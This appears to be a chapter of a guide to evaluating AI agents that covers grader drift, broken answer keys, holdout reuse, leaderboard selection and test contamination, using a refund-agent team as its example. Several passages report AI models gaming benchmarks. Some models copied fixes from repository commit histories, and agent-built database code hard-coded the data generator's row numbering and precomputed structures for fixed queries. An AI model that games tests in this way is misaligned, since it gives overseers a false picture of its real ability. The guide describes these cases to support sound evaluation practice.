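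Once the team has measured the error rates, it should freeze the grader's model version, prompt, rubric and settings, because changing any of them can change the score. When Ma and colleagues replaced their grader with Qwen 3.5-397B and kept the same rubric, Claude 4.5 Opus rose from 48.8% to 58.5%, and the small Qwen 3.5-4B rose from 11.6% to 21.3%. The ranking of models hardly changed, but a team that graded its old version with the original grader and its new version with the replacement could mistake the change of grader for an improvement of about ten points.

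As Fiedler notes, if the team has to change the grader, it can run the new one on saved conversations that people have already labelled, so the team doesn't need new labels. It then recalculates the grader's error rates and regrades both versions of the system. The team should also rerun the grader on the labelled set from time to time, in case a provider has updated a hosted grader without notice.

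*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It tells evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, and to use the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every system they compare. If they refine a rubric, they should document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

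### Wrong answer keys and broken tests

A grader that is an ordinary program can be wrong too, if the expected result is wrong. Suppose someone mistypes a delivery date, so that an order in the refund test is 14 days old instead of 41. The customer is now entitled to a refund, but the answer key still requires a refusal. An agent that reads the record correctly will fail this item every time, and a hundred repeats will only make the failure look more certain. Two such items in a set of 50 add four percentage points to the failure rate of an otherwise perfect agent. A test can also be too lenient, for example if it checks whether the agent sent money but not whether it promised to send it later.

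Faults in benchmark tasks are common. Researchers have found them even in SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks that people had screened. For MM-ToolSandBox, Ma and colleagues closely examined 300 generated scenarios that had already passed an automated quality check. They corrected about 50 and discarded 42, so nearly a third had a fault. Often the starting database lacked a record that the task needed.

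Ma and colleagues first gave a strong model the expected final state, the completion criteria and the list of expected tools. If the model still failed, the scenario was probably faulty. Experts then read every scenario, including those the model had passed, because a task can be solvable and still not match what the user asked for.

The refund team can start with the items that both versions fail on every trial, since either the agent or the key must be wrong. In a paired comparison, both versions score the same on these items, so they only waste trials. A faulty key does more harm when the two versions behave differently. If the new version starts reading delivery dates correctly, the item with the mistyped date will count against it. The team should correct the key and regrade the saved conversations of both versions, including any that passed under the old key.

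## Why must tuning and final measurement use different items?

Once its answer key is corrected, the refund team goes back to improving the agent. It writes twenty variants of the prompt, runs each one once on the same 100 customer requests, and keeps the variant with the highest score. That score will be too high because the team used the same requests to choose the variant and to measure it. This is true even though nobody trained the model on those requests or copied their answers into the prompt.

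Suppose all twenty variants really handle 80% of requests correctly. With 100 requests the standard error is 4 points, so a few variants will score in the low 70s and a few in the high 80s by luck. If their errors are independent, the highest of the twenty scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value:

80% + 1.87 × 4 points ≈ 87.5%

The team would see a gain of more than seven points from edits that achieved nothing. An ordinary confidence interval does not correct for this. For 88 successes in 100 trials, Wilson's formula gives 80.2% to 93.0%, which just excludes the true 80%. Trying more variants increases the bias, and using more items reduces it. The table shows the average best score when every variant's true score is 80%:

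| Variants tried | 100 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 84.7% | 81.5% |
| 20 | 87.5% | 82.4% |
| 100 | 90.0% | 83.2% |

These figures would be right if each variant had its own set of requests. Variants that share a set tend to fail on the same hard requests, so the best one stands out less. If r is the correlation between two variants' scores, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − r). With a correlation of 0.625, the intraclass correlation in the earlier example, the best of twenty averages 84.6%. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) give these shared failures as one reason reusing a test set does less damage than the theory for independent errors suggests.

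Running the winner again on the same 100 requests would remove only the bias that came from lucky trials. Its wording may also happen to suit a few of those requests, and that advantage would remain in every rerun, so only new requests can remove it.

### When each edit builds on the last

Teams usually make one edit at a time, keeping each edit that raises the score, rather than writing twenty variants in advance. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) distinguishes this from evaluating a batch of finished models at once. When later choices depend on earlier scores, the resulting bias is called adaptive overfitting. It can grow much faster than the bias from evaluating a batch, because small chance gains add up.

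Blum and Hardt (*The Ladder*, 2015) use an attack on a machine-learning competition's leaderboard to show how quickly repeated scoring on the same items can inflate a score. Suppose the organiser scores entries on 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers, and a participant submits 1,000 lists of random guesses and sees each list's score. The best single list will get about 52.6% right. But if the participant keeps only the lists that scored above 50%, roughly half of them, and takes a majority vote on each answer, the result will get about 61%. On any other questions it would still get 50%, because the participant has learned nothing about the subject. The bias from picking the best of k random lists grows with √(log k), while the bias from combining them grows with √k.

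Tuning on test items can inflate the score even when nobody cheats. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst following a common routine on data with 10,000 variables of random noise and a random label to predict. The analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the training data, checked each one against a holdout of 10,000 examples, and combined 500 that passed. The resulting predictor scored over 63% on that holdout, although no predictor could do better than 50% on new data. A team that keeps every prompt sentence that raised its test score is following much the same routine.

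### Three sets of items

In its July 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends dividing the items into three sets that do not overlap:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, for trying things by hand and reading the answers
- a tuning set with 70 to 80% of the items, for comparing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set with the other 20 to 30%, for the final measurement only

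The exploratory and tuning sets are both development sets, and the evaluation set is the holdout. Evaluators should record every setting they tried, including those they discarded, so that readers can judge how much selection preceded the final score.

The percentages are a rule of thumb. According to a footnote in the guidance, the absolute size of the sets usually matters more, and someone with a very large collection does not need to use 70 to 80% of it for tuning. For a release decision, this footnote is more useful than the percentages. If the refund team has 200 requests and keeps a quarter of them for the end, it will measure the final version on only 50. With two failures, the interval would again run from 1.1% to 13.5%, which is so wide that the test would be little help in deciding whether to release.

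The guidance is mainly about getting the best performance from a model, which means comparing many settings. The refund team's release gate has a different purpose and may need 1,500 untouched requests. The team has 2,000 in total, so it would do better to reverse the proportions and tune on 500, because a large tuning set can't make up for a final set that is too small to detect a bad version. It will then choose between prompts less reliably, but the final measurement will show if it chose badly.

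### Keeping near-duplicates on one side

A random split works only if the items are unrelated. Suppose the team's collection contains five rewordings of each request, and each item is assigned to the tuning set with 75% probability. For an item in the evaluation set, the chance that at least one of the other four rewordings is in the tuning set is 1 − 0.25^4, or 99.6%. The team would be measuring the agent almost entirely on requests it had already used to tune the prompt.

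The remedy is to divide the items by group instead of individually. The team labels each item with the customer, conversation and template it came from, puts items that share any label in one group, and randomly assigns each whole group to tuning or final measurement. It can then search for remaining pairs with nearly the same text. All trials of an item also stay together.

Grouping also shows how much independent data the team has. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, describe a competition with about 4,000 test examples, all of them brain recordings from the same seven people, and treat it as having a very small test set. If a few templates produced most of the refund requests, the team's evaluation set is small in the same way, and the team should use the clustered standard error for its result.

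The right grouping depends on what will be new after release. If most customers will be new, the team should split the items by customer. If it expects new kinds of excuse, it should keep some kinds entirely out of the tuning set.

Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026) describes a database engine fitted to both a benchmark's queries and the program that generates its data. AI agents wrote the engine, GenDB-V, and its developers reported speeds 22 to 61 times those of two established engines. The benchmark, TPC-H, consists of 22 fixed queries on artificial data. For most of the queries, the agents had built special data structures in advance, such as a list of suppliers already sorted in the order that one query needs. In another mode of the engine, they had hard-coded how the data generator numbers its rows, for example that customer k is always in row k − 1. New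 queries would expose the special data structures, but the hard-coded numbering would still work on new data from the same generator, so only data from another source would expose it.

### What a look costs

A holdout's score is unbiased only until the team uses what it learned from the holdout to change the agent. After that, the size of the bias depends on how much the team learned.

Dwork and colleagues measure this by counting the answers the team could have received. If the team learns only "release" or "hold" and stops at the first "release", it can reach a fifth attempt only after four holds in a row. The fifth version can therefore reflect only one fact about the holdout, that the first four versions did not pass. This means the chance of releasing at least one unacceptable version is at most five times the chance for a single attempt. The refund team's gate has an error rate of up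 to 5%, so five attempts on the same requests could raise it to 25%. To keep the total at 5%, the team can test each attempt at 1%, which takes roughly 50% more requests.

If the team sees the number of failures on 1,500 requests, there are 1,501 possible counts. Two looks can then produce more than two million different histories, each of which might lead to a different third version, so counting histories no longer gives a useful guarantee. Reading the failed conversations reveals far more than a count, since a developer can write a line in the prompt for each failure.

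### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues also designed a method, Thresholdout, that lets a team consult one holdout many times. The team accesses the holdout through a program that hides most of what it computes. The team first sets a threshold, for example 4 points, and a limit on how many times the program may reveal a holdout score.

1. The team submits a variant, and the program computes its score on both the development set and the holdout.
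2. The program compares the gap between the two scores with the threshold, after adding some random noise to the threshold.
3. If the gap is smaller, the program returns the development score. The team learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
4. If the gap is larger, the program returns the holdout score with random noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

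A variant that has not overfitted uses up none of the budget, so a careful team can ask many questions. The noise limits any single item's influence on the answers, an idea from research on protecting the privacy of people in a database. In the simulation with random data, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. In a second simulation, where 20 of the variables carried a weak signal, the analyst could still find a good predictor.

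The mathematical guarantee requires far more data than most teams have. If the refund team wants to ask 100 questions, allow ten of them to draw on the budget, and have every answer fall within 5 points of the truth with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 55 million holdout items. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those settings for direct use, and their simulations used much looser ones with 10,000 items. With a few hundred items, chance alone would often push the gap past a threshold of 4 points. A team that has only a small holdout gets more protection from asking fewer questions.

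### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's method needs no development score and is simpler to run. It reports a new result only if the result clearly beats the best one so far. For the refund agent, with a step of one percentage point, it works like this:

1. The team submits a version, and the program computes its failure rate on the holdout.
2. If the rate is more than one point below the best published rate, the program rounds it to the nearest point and publishes it as the new best.
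3. Otherwise, the program repeats the old best.

If failure rates are rounded to the nearest whole percent, a team whose four versions fail 5.0%, 4.6%, 3.7% and 4.4% of the time sees 5%, 5%, 4% and 4%. It can't tell that the second version did slightly better than the first, so it can't build on a difference that may be luck. A rate that starts at 5% can fall by a full point only a few times, so the team learns little from the holdout however many versions it submits.

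Choosing the step in advance is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets it automatically. This version counts an improvement over the previous best if it exceeds one standard error of the paired difference. The test is lenient, at about the 15% significance level, and they describe it as a heuristic.

In Blum and Hardt's experiments, this version showed only a small bias under the random-guessing attack. They also reran a real contest from the competition site Kaggle, with 1,785 submissions, and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle had, so the protection had very little effect on honest participants. The protection weakens if people keep several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company has the same problem if five groups each keep their own best score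 on the same holdout.

### Why public test sets held up

Researchers who checked test sets that thousands of others had reused for years found much less damage than they had feared, although by this reasoning those test sets should be worthless.

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled pictures, by repeating the original collection process as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They concluded that the new pictures were probably slightly harder. If overfitting had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the longest period of tuning. Instead, the more accurate models, which were mostly the later ones, tended to lose less, and the ranking hardly changed. Each point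 gained on the old ImageNet set corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one.

Kaggle's competitions allow a cleaner check for overfitting to a reused test set. Kaggle splits each test set into a public part, which gives the scores participants see during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner. The split is usually random, so the two parts should be equally hard. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 competitions, some with tens of thousands of submissions. Even among the top entries, the difference that overfitting might explain was typically below one percentage point. The clearest exceptions had very small test sets or a split that was not random. They suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting, and they question whether limiting reuse makes results more reliable.

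The size of the sets explains much of this. With 10,000 items and a true score of 80%, the standard error is 0.4 points, so even the best of 100 independent variants would score only about one point above its true score. Blum and Hardt suggest another reason: researchers who use a test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the bias directly in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, training 36,000 models on five datasets. For each kind of model, they tried 30 random settings at a time and chose the best either on a separate validation set or on the test set itself. Choosing on the test set raised the average score by 0.1 to 2.8 points, usually less than the normal variation between runs. When they tuned every model on the test set, the rankings barely changed. But when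 they tuned only one model that way, it overtook at least one better model in 18 of 40 cases.

A team makes nearly that same unequal comparison in a careless release test when it compares a new prompt tuned on the test items with an old prompt that was not. Fregonara and colleagues also warn that random search is a mild form of tuning, and that methods that learn from earlier scores could overfit more. A developer who reads the failures and then edits the prompt is learning from much more than scores.

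Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the reusable holdout, Ladder and Kaggle papers, has since written a book on benchmarks. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". His essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* explains that statisticians wanted test sets locked away, while machine-learning researchers put them on the internet. Progress continued because model rankings carried over to new data, even though accuracy figures did not. Hardt doubts that public test sets will work as well for language models, partly because nobody can control which test questions appear in their training data.

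The older findings offer the refund team little reassurance, because the shop needs to know the failure rate itself, which is the kind of number that did not carry over. The shop also has at most 1,500 final items. Limits on reuse are worthwhile for a set this small, even if they may do little for a public benchmark with 10,000 examples.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Publishing only the best of many scores can inflate a model's place on a leaderboard even if the questions are always new, as on Chatbot Arena, where visitors write their own prompts. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of the site's contests between models and found that the site let some companies test many variants in private and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 in one month before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their errors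 independent, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors too high.

In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, choosing the best of ten variants raised the published score by about 100 points, which on the Arena's scale means winning about 64% of contests against a previously equal opponent. Some of such a gain can be real, because variants differ in quality and a company may sensibly release the best one. Readers can't tell how much is real from the published score, because they don't know how many other variants there were. Singh and colleagues also point out that the variant on the leaderboard may not be the one the public can use.

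LMArena, the site's operator, replied that every company was welcome to submit more models, and that it is not unfair if some choose to test more than others. This answers the complaint about equal treatment but not the statistical one, because if every company submitted 27 variants and published its best, all the published scores would be too high. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper.

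"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that Chatbot Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each company to a disclosed number of variants at a time, for example three. A company could apply the same rules internally. A chart that shows a product manager one excellent result should also show the number of discarded attempts.

### Rules for the refund team's holdout

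The refund team can protect its final set with five rules:

1. Someone who does not work on the agent keeps the holdout and runs the gate. The developers can't open the items, and neither can any coding agent that edits the prompt for them.
2. The developers learn only whether the decision is to release or to hold. The keeper withholds the failure rates and the conversations.
3. The team fixes the number of attempts beforehand, for example five, and tests each one at the 1% level. An attempt counts even if the team later abandons that version. It does not count if the run crashed before anyone saw a result.
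4. The holdout becomes development data when a version passes, when the attempts run out, or when anyone uses other information from it to change the agent.
5. The team then adds the old items to the tuning set and draws a new holdout.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends the same step for a series of competitions, with each old test set becoming a validation set for the next round. Retiring a holdout makes sense even after a success, because the version that passed was probably a little lucky on those items. If the team compared the next version with it on the same set, the next version would look worse than it is.

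The second rule will annoy developers, who want to know why their version did not pass. They can look for the reason in the tuning set. The team can also run regular checks on a separate intermediate set and show developers only a summary score, perhaps through the Ladder. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) describes this arrangement as a four-way split and suggests that the summary score warns participants when they are overfitting. The keeper should still read the failed conversations for grading errors and correct any for both versions. If one of those conversations shows the agent giving a customer someone else's address, the keeper should tell the developers at once and retire the holdout.

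How strict the team needs to be depends on how easily it can replace the items. The shop receives 20,000 out-of-policy requests a year, enough for about 13 sets of 1,500, so it can usually draw a new holdout for each release. A team whose items take experts days to write may have to use one holdout for a year, so it should plan its few attempts to last that long.

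## How do test items leak, and what does keeping them private achieve?

The refund team's rules control what its developers learn from the holdout, but the model can learn from it too. If a test request and its correct outcome were in the model's training data, or the model finds the outcome during the test, a pass is weak evidence of how the agent will treat a new customer. This contamination can make a test set unreliable even if nobody has used it for tuning.

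### How items reach a model

Much contamination begins in pretraining, when a model learns from a huge collection of mostly web text. Benchmark makers often post their questions and answers online. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets. A developer who excludes the original file may therefore still collect a copy.

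The copy may also be a paraphrase, a translation, or a problem that another model wrote after seeing the original. Filters that look for matching text miss these versions.

Test items can also leak during post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Xu and colleagues (2024) that found strong evidence of leakage in pretraining or post-training for about half of 31 models. Training on similar tasks is harmless if it makes the model better at all such tasks. But if the refund team fine-tunes a model on last year's support conversations and draws the holdout from the same conversations, it has trained the model on the test itself.

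Testing can also leak items. Anyone who tests a model through its provider's interface sends the provider every prompt in plain text, as Trask and colleagues point out. The provider could then keep the prompts and train its next model on them. The refund team may send the answers too, because the instructions for a grader that runs on a hosted model often include the expected result.

Sometimes the answer is in the test environment. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, dropped the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how Epoch guards against this on a related benchmark by blocking network access and deleting all history later than the problem the model has to fix. The refund team could make the same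 mistake by leaving an employee's note reading "refund refused" in an order record, where the agent could read it. The team should restore each record to its state when the customer wrote.

### Answers found by search

An agent with web access can look up a published test while taking it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, had the agent Tongyi DeepResearch answer questions from six medical benchmarks and checked what it found. They distinguish three levels of leakage:

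- A search returns links to a benchmark or an exam site.
- The agent opens a page with the question but no answer.
- The agent opens a page with both.

On MedMCQA, one of the older benchmarks, the agent found the answers to 507 of 2,089 questions, nearly a quarter. On the other five benchmarks, it found the answers to between 1% and 8% of the questions. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent, opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from another benchmark, MedQA.

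The effect on the scores was smaller than these counts suggest. Tongyi DeepResearch got about 95% of the leaked MedMCQA questions right, but also about 85% of the others. Leaving out the leaked questions would lower its score by only two or three points.

Wang and colleagues report score inflation of up to 4% on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That figure matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 (24.8%) and on the 77 for which no search returned a suspicious link (20.8%). The standard error of a score on 77 questions is more than four points, so the gap could easily be chance. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149, and leaving those out lowers the score by 1.5 points. The comparison also assumes that the 77 questions are as hard as the rest, which is doubtful because an agent searches longer on hard questions and so has more chances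 to find a suspicious link.

A company's own archive can leak in the same way. If the refund agent can search past support tickets, it may find the conversation that became the test item, along with the employee's decision. The team can hide those tickets during the test. It should also save the agent's searches and the pages it opened, so someone can check whether it found the answer.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

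OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after three experts had reviewed each task, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

To look for faults, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

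| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details the task never mentions | 35.5% |
| Tests check for extra features the task never mentions | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, but the description doesn't mention that name, so a correct solution that calls the function anything else will fail. In another task, the description covers one bug, but the tests check the fixes for three.

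These faults increase the advantage a model gets from contamination, because a model that has memorized the original fix can also meet the unstated requirements. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, and the model's reasoning contained information about that parameter from a later version of the software.

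OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task for up to 15 turns to try to get them to reveal what they remembered. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so when given only the task's identification number. The audit proves that the models had been exposed to some tasks, but OpenAI published examples of strong contamination without counting the cases or estimating how many points they added to the scores.

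The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full set of 500. If a model could not pass any of them honestly, its highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Claude Fable 5's later score of 95% means it passed at least 57 of the 82. We can't tell from the score alone whether it guessed some of the hidden requirements from each project's conventions or remembered them.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because its own probe had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there. In July, OpenAI audited the benchmark's public tasks and judged about 30% of them to be broken (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). It withdrew the recommendation five months after making it. In the eight months before the audit, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%.

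### How much does exposure raise a score?

An early way to check whether test items had leaked was to write a new test that resembled the old one. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues compared GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems, with GSM1k, a private set written to match it. Al-Lawati and colleagues report that accuracy fell by up to 13% on the private set for popular model families such as Mistral. A gap like this may come from exposure to the public problems, but also from the new problems being slightly harder.

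Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, removed that doubt with an experiment. He wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, half in the database language SQL and half in Python. Each offers four plausible values to complete a program, and the right one depends on a private fact that nobody can work out from the task. The experiment ran as follows:

1. Divide the tasks at random into two balanced halves, A and B.
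2. Train one copy of a model on the private facts for half A, and another copy on those for half B.
3. Test both copies on every task, 16 times each.
4. For each task, subtract the success rate of the copy that had not seen its fact from that of the copy that had.

Every task is compared with itself, so differences in difficulty cancel out. The results for two models were:

| Model and language | Not exposed | Exposed | Gain in points |
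|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 |

All four 95% intervals exclude zero, so exposure clearly caused the gains, but their size is harder to generalize. Each copy trained on every fact 64 times, far more often than an obscure test item is likely to appear in a model's training data. However, Singh applied the extra training at only 28 to 44% of its full strength, and other settings could have given quite different gains. The tasks are also artificial, because a model can only guess without the private fact.

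Exposure helped Gemma more on SQL and Mistral more on Python, so a team cannot subtract a standard correction from a suspicious score. Singh also cites an experiment in which Schaeffer and colleagues (2026) put copies of a maths test into training data. More copies raised the score more, and Trask and colleagues add that the inflation grew with model size.

### Looking for traces of exposure

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test items. Al-Lawati and colleagues report that such a search for GPT-3 flagged more than 90% of the examples in some benchmarks. This method requires access to the training data, which outsiders seldom have, and it misses paraphrases. A match also doesn't show that the leak raised the model's score. Ganhotra cites Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who found a gap of 32 to 62.5% between a model's results on the coding problems most like its training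 data and those least like it. Some of that gap may exist because common exercises are easier.

A canary string is a long random code that benchmark makers put in every file containing test items. Developers can then remove any document containing the string from their training data. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it was almost certainly trained on one of the files. The method fails when someone copies the questions without the string.

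Another check uses the order of the items. Suppose a benchmark lists its questions in an arbitrary order. A model that has never seen the file has no reason to prefer that order, so a tester can compare the probability it gives to the published order with the probabilities of many shuffled ones:

p-value = (1 + number of shuffles at least as probable) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If the published order is more probable than all 99 shuffles, the p-value is 1/100. The guarantee against false alarms is exact, which is rare among these methods. But the tester needs the model's token probabilities, and the test will miss items that appeared in the training data one at a time or in a different order.

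Testers without those probabilities can reword the items and see whether the score drops. LeakScale shows that this check can miss leakage almost entirely. Exposure raised accuracy by an average of 6.33 points on the original tasks and 6.28 on paraphrases of them. A tester who compared the two versions would have found almost no difference and might have concluded that the model had not seen the items. On versions with a different program structure, the average gain was still 4.05 points.

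Leaked test items are even harder to detect in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (October 2025) tested ten detection methods on models that its researchers had deliberately trained on test items. The methods could at first detect items used as worked examples in training. That evidence largely disappeared after further reinforcement learning on clean problems, in which the model practises and receives rewards for good answers. When the researchers trained an already advanced reasoning model on worked solutions to test items, there was little evidence from the start.

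A positive result from these checks is therefore much more informative than a negative one. New items are the best protection, provided they were written after the model's training ended and aren't just old items with the names changed.

### Protecting items in practice

Benchmark makers who publish their items can at least make accidental collection less likely. OpenAI recommends password-protected files and strict filtering for canary strings. Encryption keeps web crawlers out of a file, but anyone with the password can still post the contents elsewhere. OpenAI also favours tasks that experts write privately, though it concedes these take a lot of work.

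A company that rents its model from a provider needs to protect the test items it sends to that provider. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the usual method has long been contracts and no-logging terms, under which the provider agrees not to store prompts. These depend on the provider keeping its word and making no mistakes.

This is probably enough for the refund team. Its test requests came from real conversations, so the provider's servers have already processed most of them. The team should check that its contract forbids training on customer data, which it would want anyway for privacy. It can also keep expected results out of prompts by having a program on the shop's own computers compare the agent's payment calls with the answer key.

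Publishing only some of the items makes it possible to measure leakage. Suppose a benchmark's makers split 1,000 items at random, publish half, and later find that a model gets 90% of the public items and 80% of the private ones right. The standard error of the difference is

√( 0.9 × 0.1 / 500 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 500 ) = 2.2 points

and the 95% interval runs from 5.6 to 14.4 points. Because the split was random, exposure to the public half, or tuning on it, is the likely cause. If the split was not random, the makers can compare the gap with that of an older model whose training ended before publication.

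The gap can still understate the leakage. LeakScale's gains on altered tasks suggest that seeing the public items could also help a model with private items that closely resemble them. If the private half has leaked too, there may be no gap.

### NIST's sequestered tests

Another approach is to give the items to a neutral organisation that runs the tests. In July, NIST (2026) launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, or AITE, a voluntary programme that tests models on data kept away from their developers. It works in four steps:

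1. A data provider gives NIST an unpublished dataset and a task to perform on it.
2. A model provider submits a model that works with NIST's interface.
3. NIST runs the model on the data in its own closed environment and scores the results.
4. NIST publishes the scores by name, with measures of uncertainty.

NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, all made up of questions about images. One has 641 items on controlling quantum dots, tiny structures that hold single electrons. Another has 10,000 items on genetic variants, and the third has 3,000 on recognising public emergencies. At launch there were results for one example model. NIST plans to expand to hundreds of tests in four phases.

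NIST treats both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material. A data provider has to trust NIST, but not the companies whose models are tested. For a hospital or laboratory with data it can't publish, this arrangement may be the only practical way to compare several models.

The refund team would still need its own test, because the programme leaves out the shop's prompt, tools and customers. NIST's *FAQs* also warn against expecting similar results on new data and tasks.

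### The double-blind pilot

Companies that own the most valuable models are reluctant to share their weights, the numbers a model learned in training, and outside testers are equally reluctant to share their questions. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot in which neither side had to give the other this information.

The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with two sets of private prompts. AVERI, an institute that verifies AI systems, used prompts that no model had ever processed, from the reserve set of the AILuminate safety benchmark. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a local context. An earlier trial, in 2024, had used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset.

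Both tests ran inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's operator can't read it. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. The model's owner prepares its weights and the code to run them. The tester prepares the prompts and the scoring code.
2. One of them starts an enclave on a cloud service. That party can switch it off but has no other special powers.
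3. The chip signs a hash of the enclave's software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. Each side checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects.
4. If the two sides need to fit their code together, they exchange dummy versions of the model and the prompts.
5. Each side sends its code and private material to the enclave through an encrypted connection.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. The owner may hide parts of it, if software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data out.
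7. When both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they agreed should receive them.

OpenMined, which makes the software that coordinated the exchange, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the testers never saw Gemini's weights and Google DeepMind never saw the prompts or the responses. The technical report gives no scores, so the pilot is evidence that the procedure can work on a real product, but not about Gemini's safety.

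The signed hash proves that a genuine chip is running particular software, but not that the software is harmless, which is why the code review matters. In the pilot, AVERI knowingly accepted an incomplete review. Gemini's code used proprietary functions that the engineers could not replace in time, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of the code or confirm that it used only approved functions.

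Trask and colleagues also acknowledge that outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system from its source code and get an identical copy, and that Google's own services signed and verified the report on what was running. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't work together against them. Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner, so the tester had to rely on it more than "double-blind" suggests. The enclave is still an improvement over sending the prompts in plain text, because it makes accidental leaks much less likely.

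Even a perfect enclave can't show that the model inside is the one customers use, or that the prompts had not leaked earlier. The encryption adds less than 5% to computing time, and most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. A government testing a model for knowledge of weapons might have reason to do this work, but a shop testing refund requests does not.

### Do private test sets last longer?

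In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones. This seems to show that keeping test items private achieves little, and they advise benchmark makers not to rely on private test sets alone.

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer separate the best models. Akhtar and colleagues measure this from the highest score, s₁, the fifth highest, s₅, and the standard error of their difference:

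R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the differences between the top five scores are within the noise. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated.

Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, far too few to show whether privacy helps. If privacy made no difference, all four would be unsaturated by chance about 6% of the time, so even that result would not have been significant at the 5% level in a simple count. Comparing the index values, as the researchers did, uses more information but could still easily miss a moderate benefit.

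The index depends heavily on how the researchers count test items. They treat a test of n items as if it had only √n, to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating. MATH-500, with 500 problems, counts as 22, and its index is 0.92. With the usual standard error, the index would be 0.14, which they would class as low. When they repeated the analysis with the full number of items, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same category.

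Saturation and leakage are different problems. If the best models all learn to handle refunds properly, a refund test will be saturated even if it stays secret. A leak can also make a test look less saturated, if the answers have reached one company's model but not its rivals'. LiveBench regularly adds new questions to limit contamination, yet it has a saturation index of 0.99, with top scores around 79%. Its questions may be uncontaminated, but they no longer distinguish the top models.

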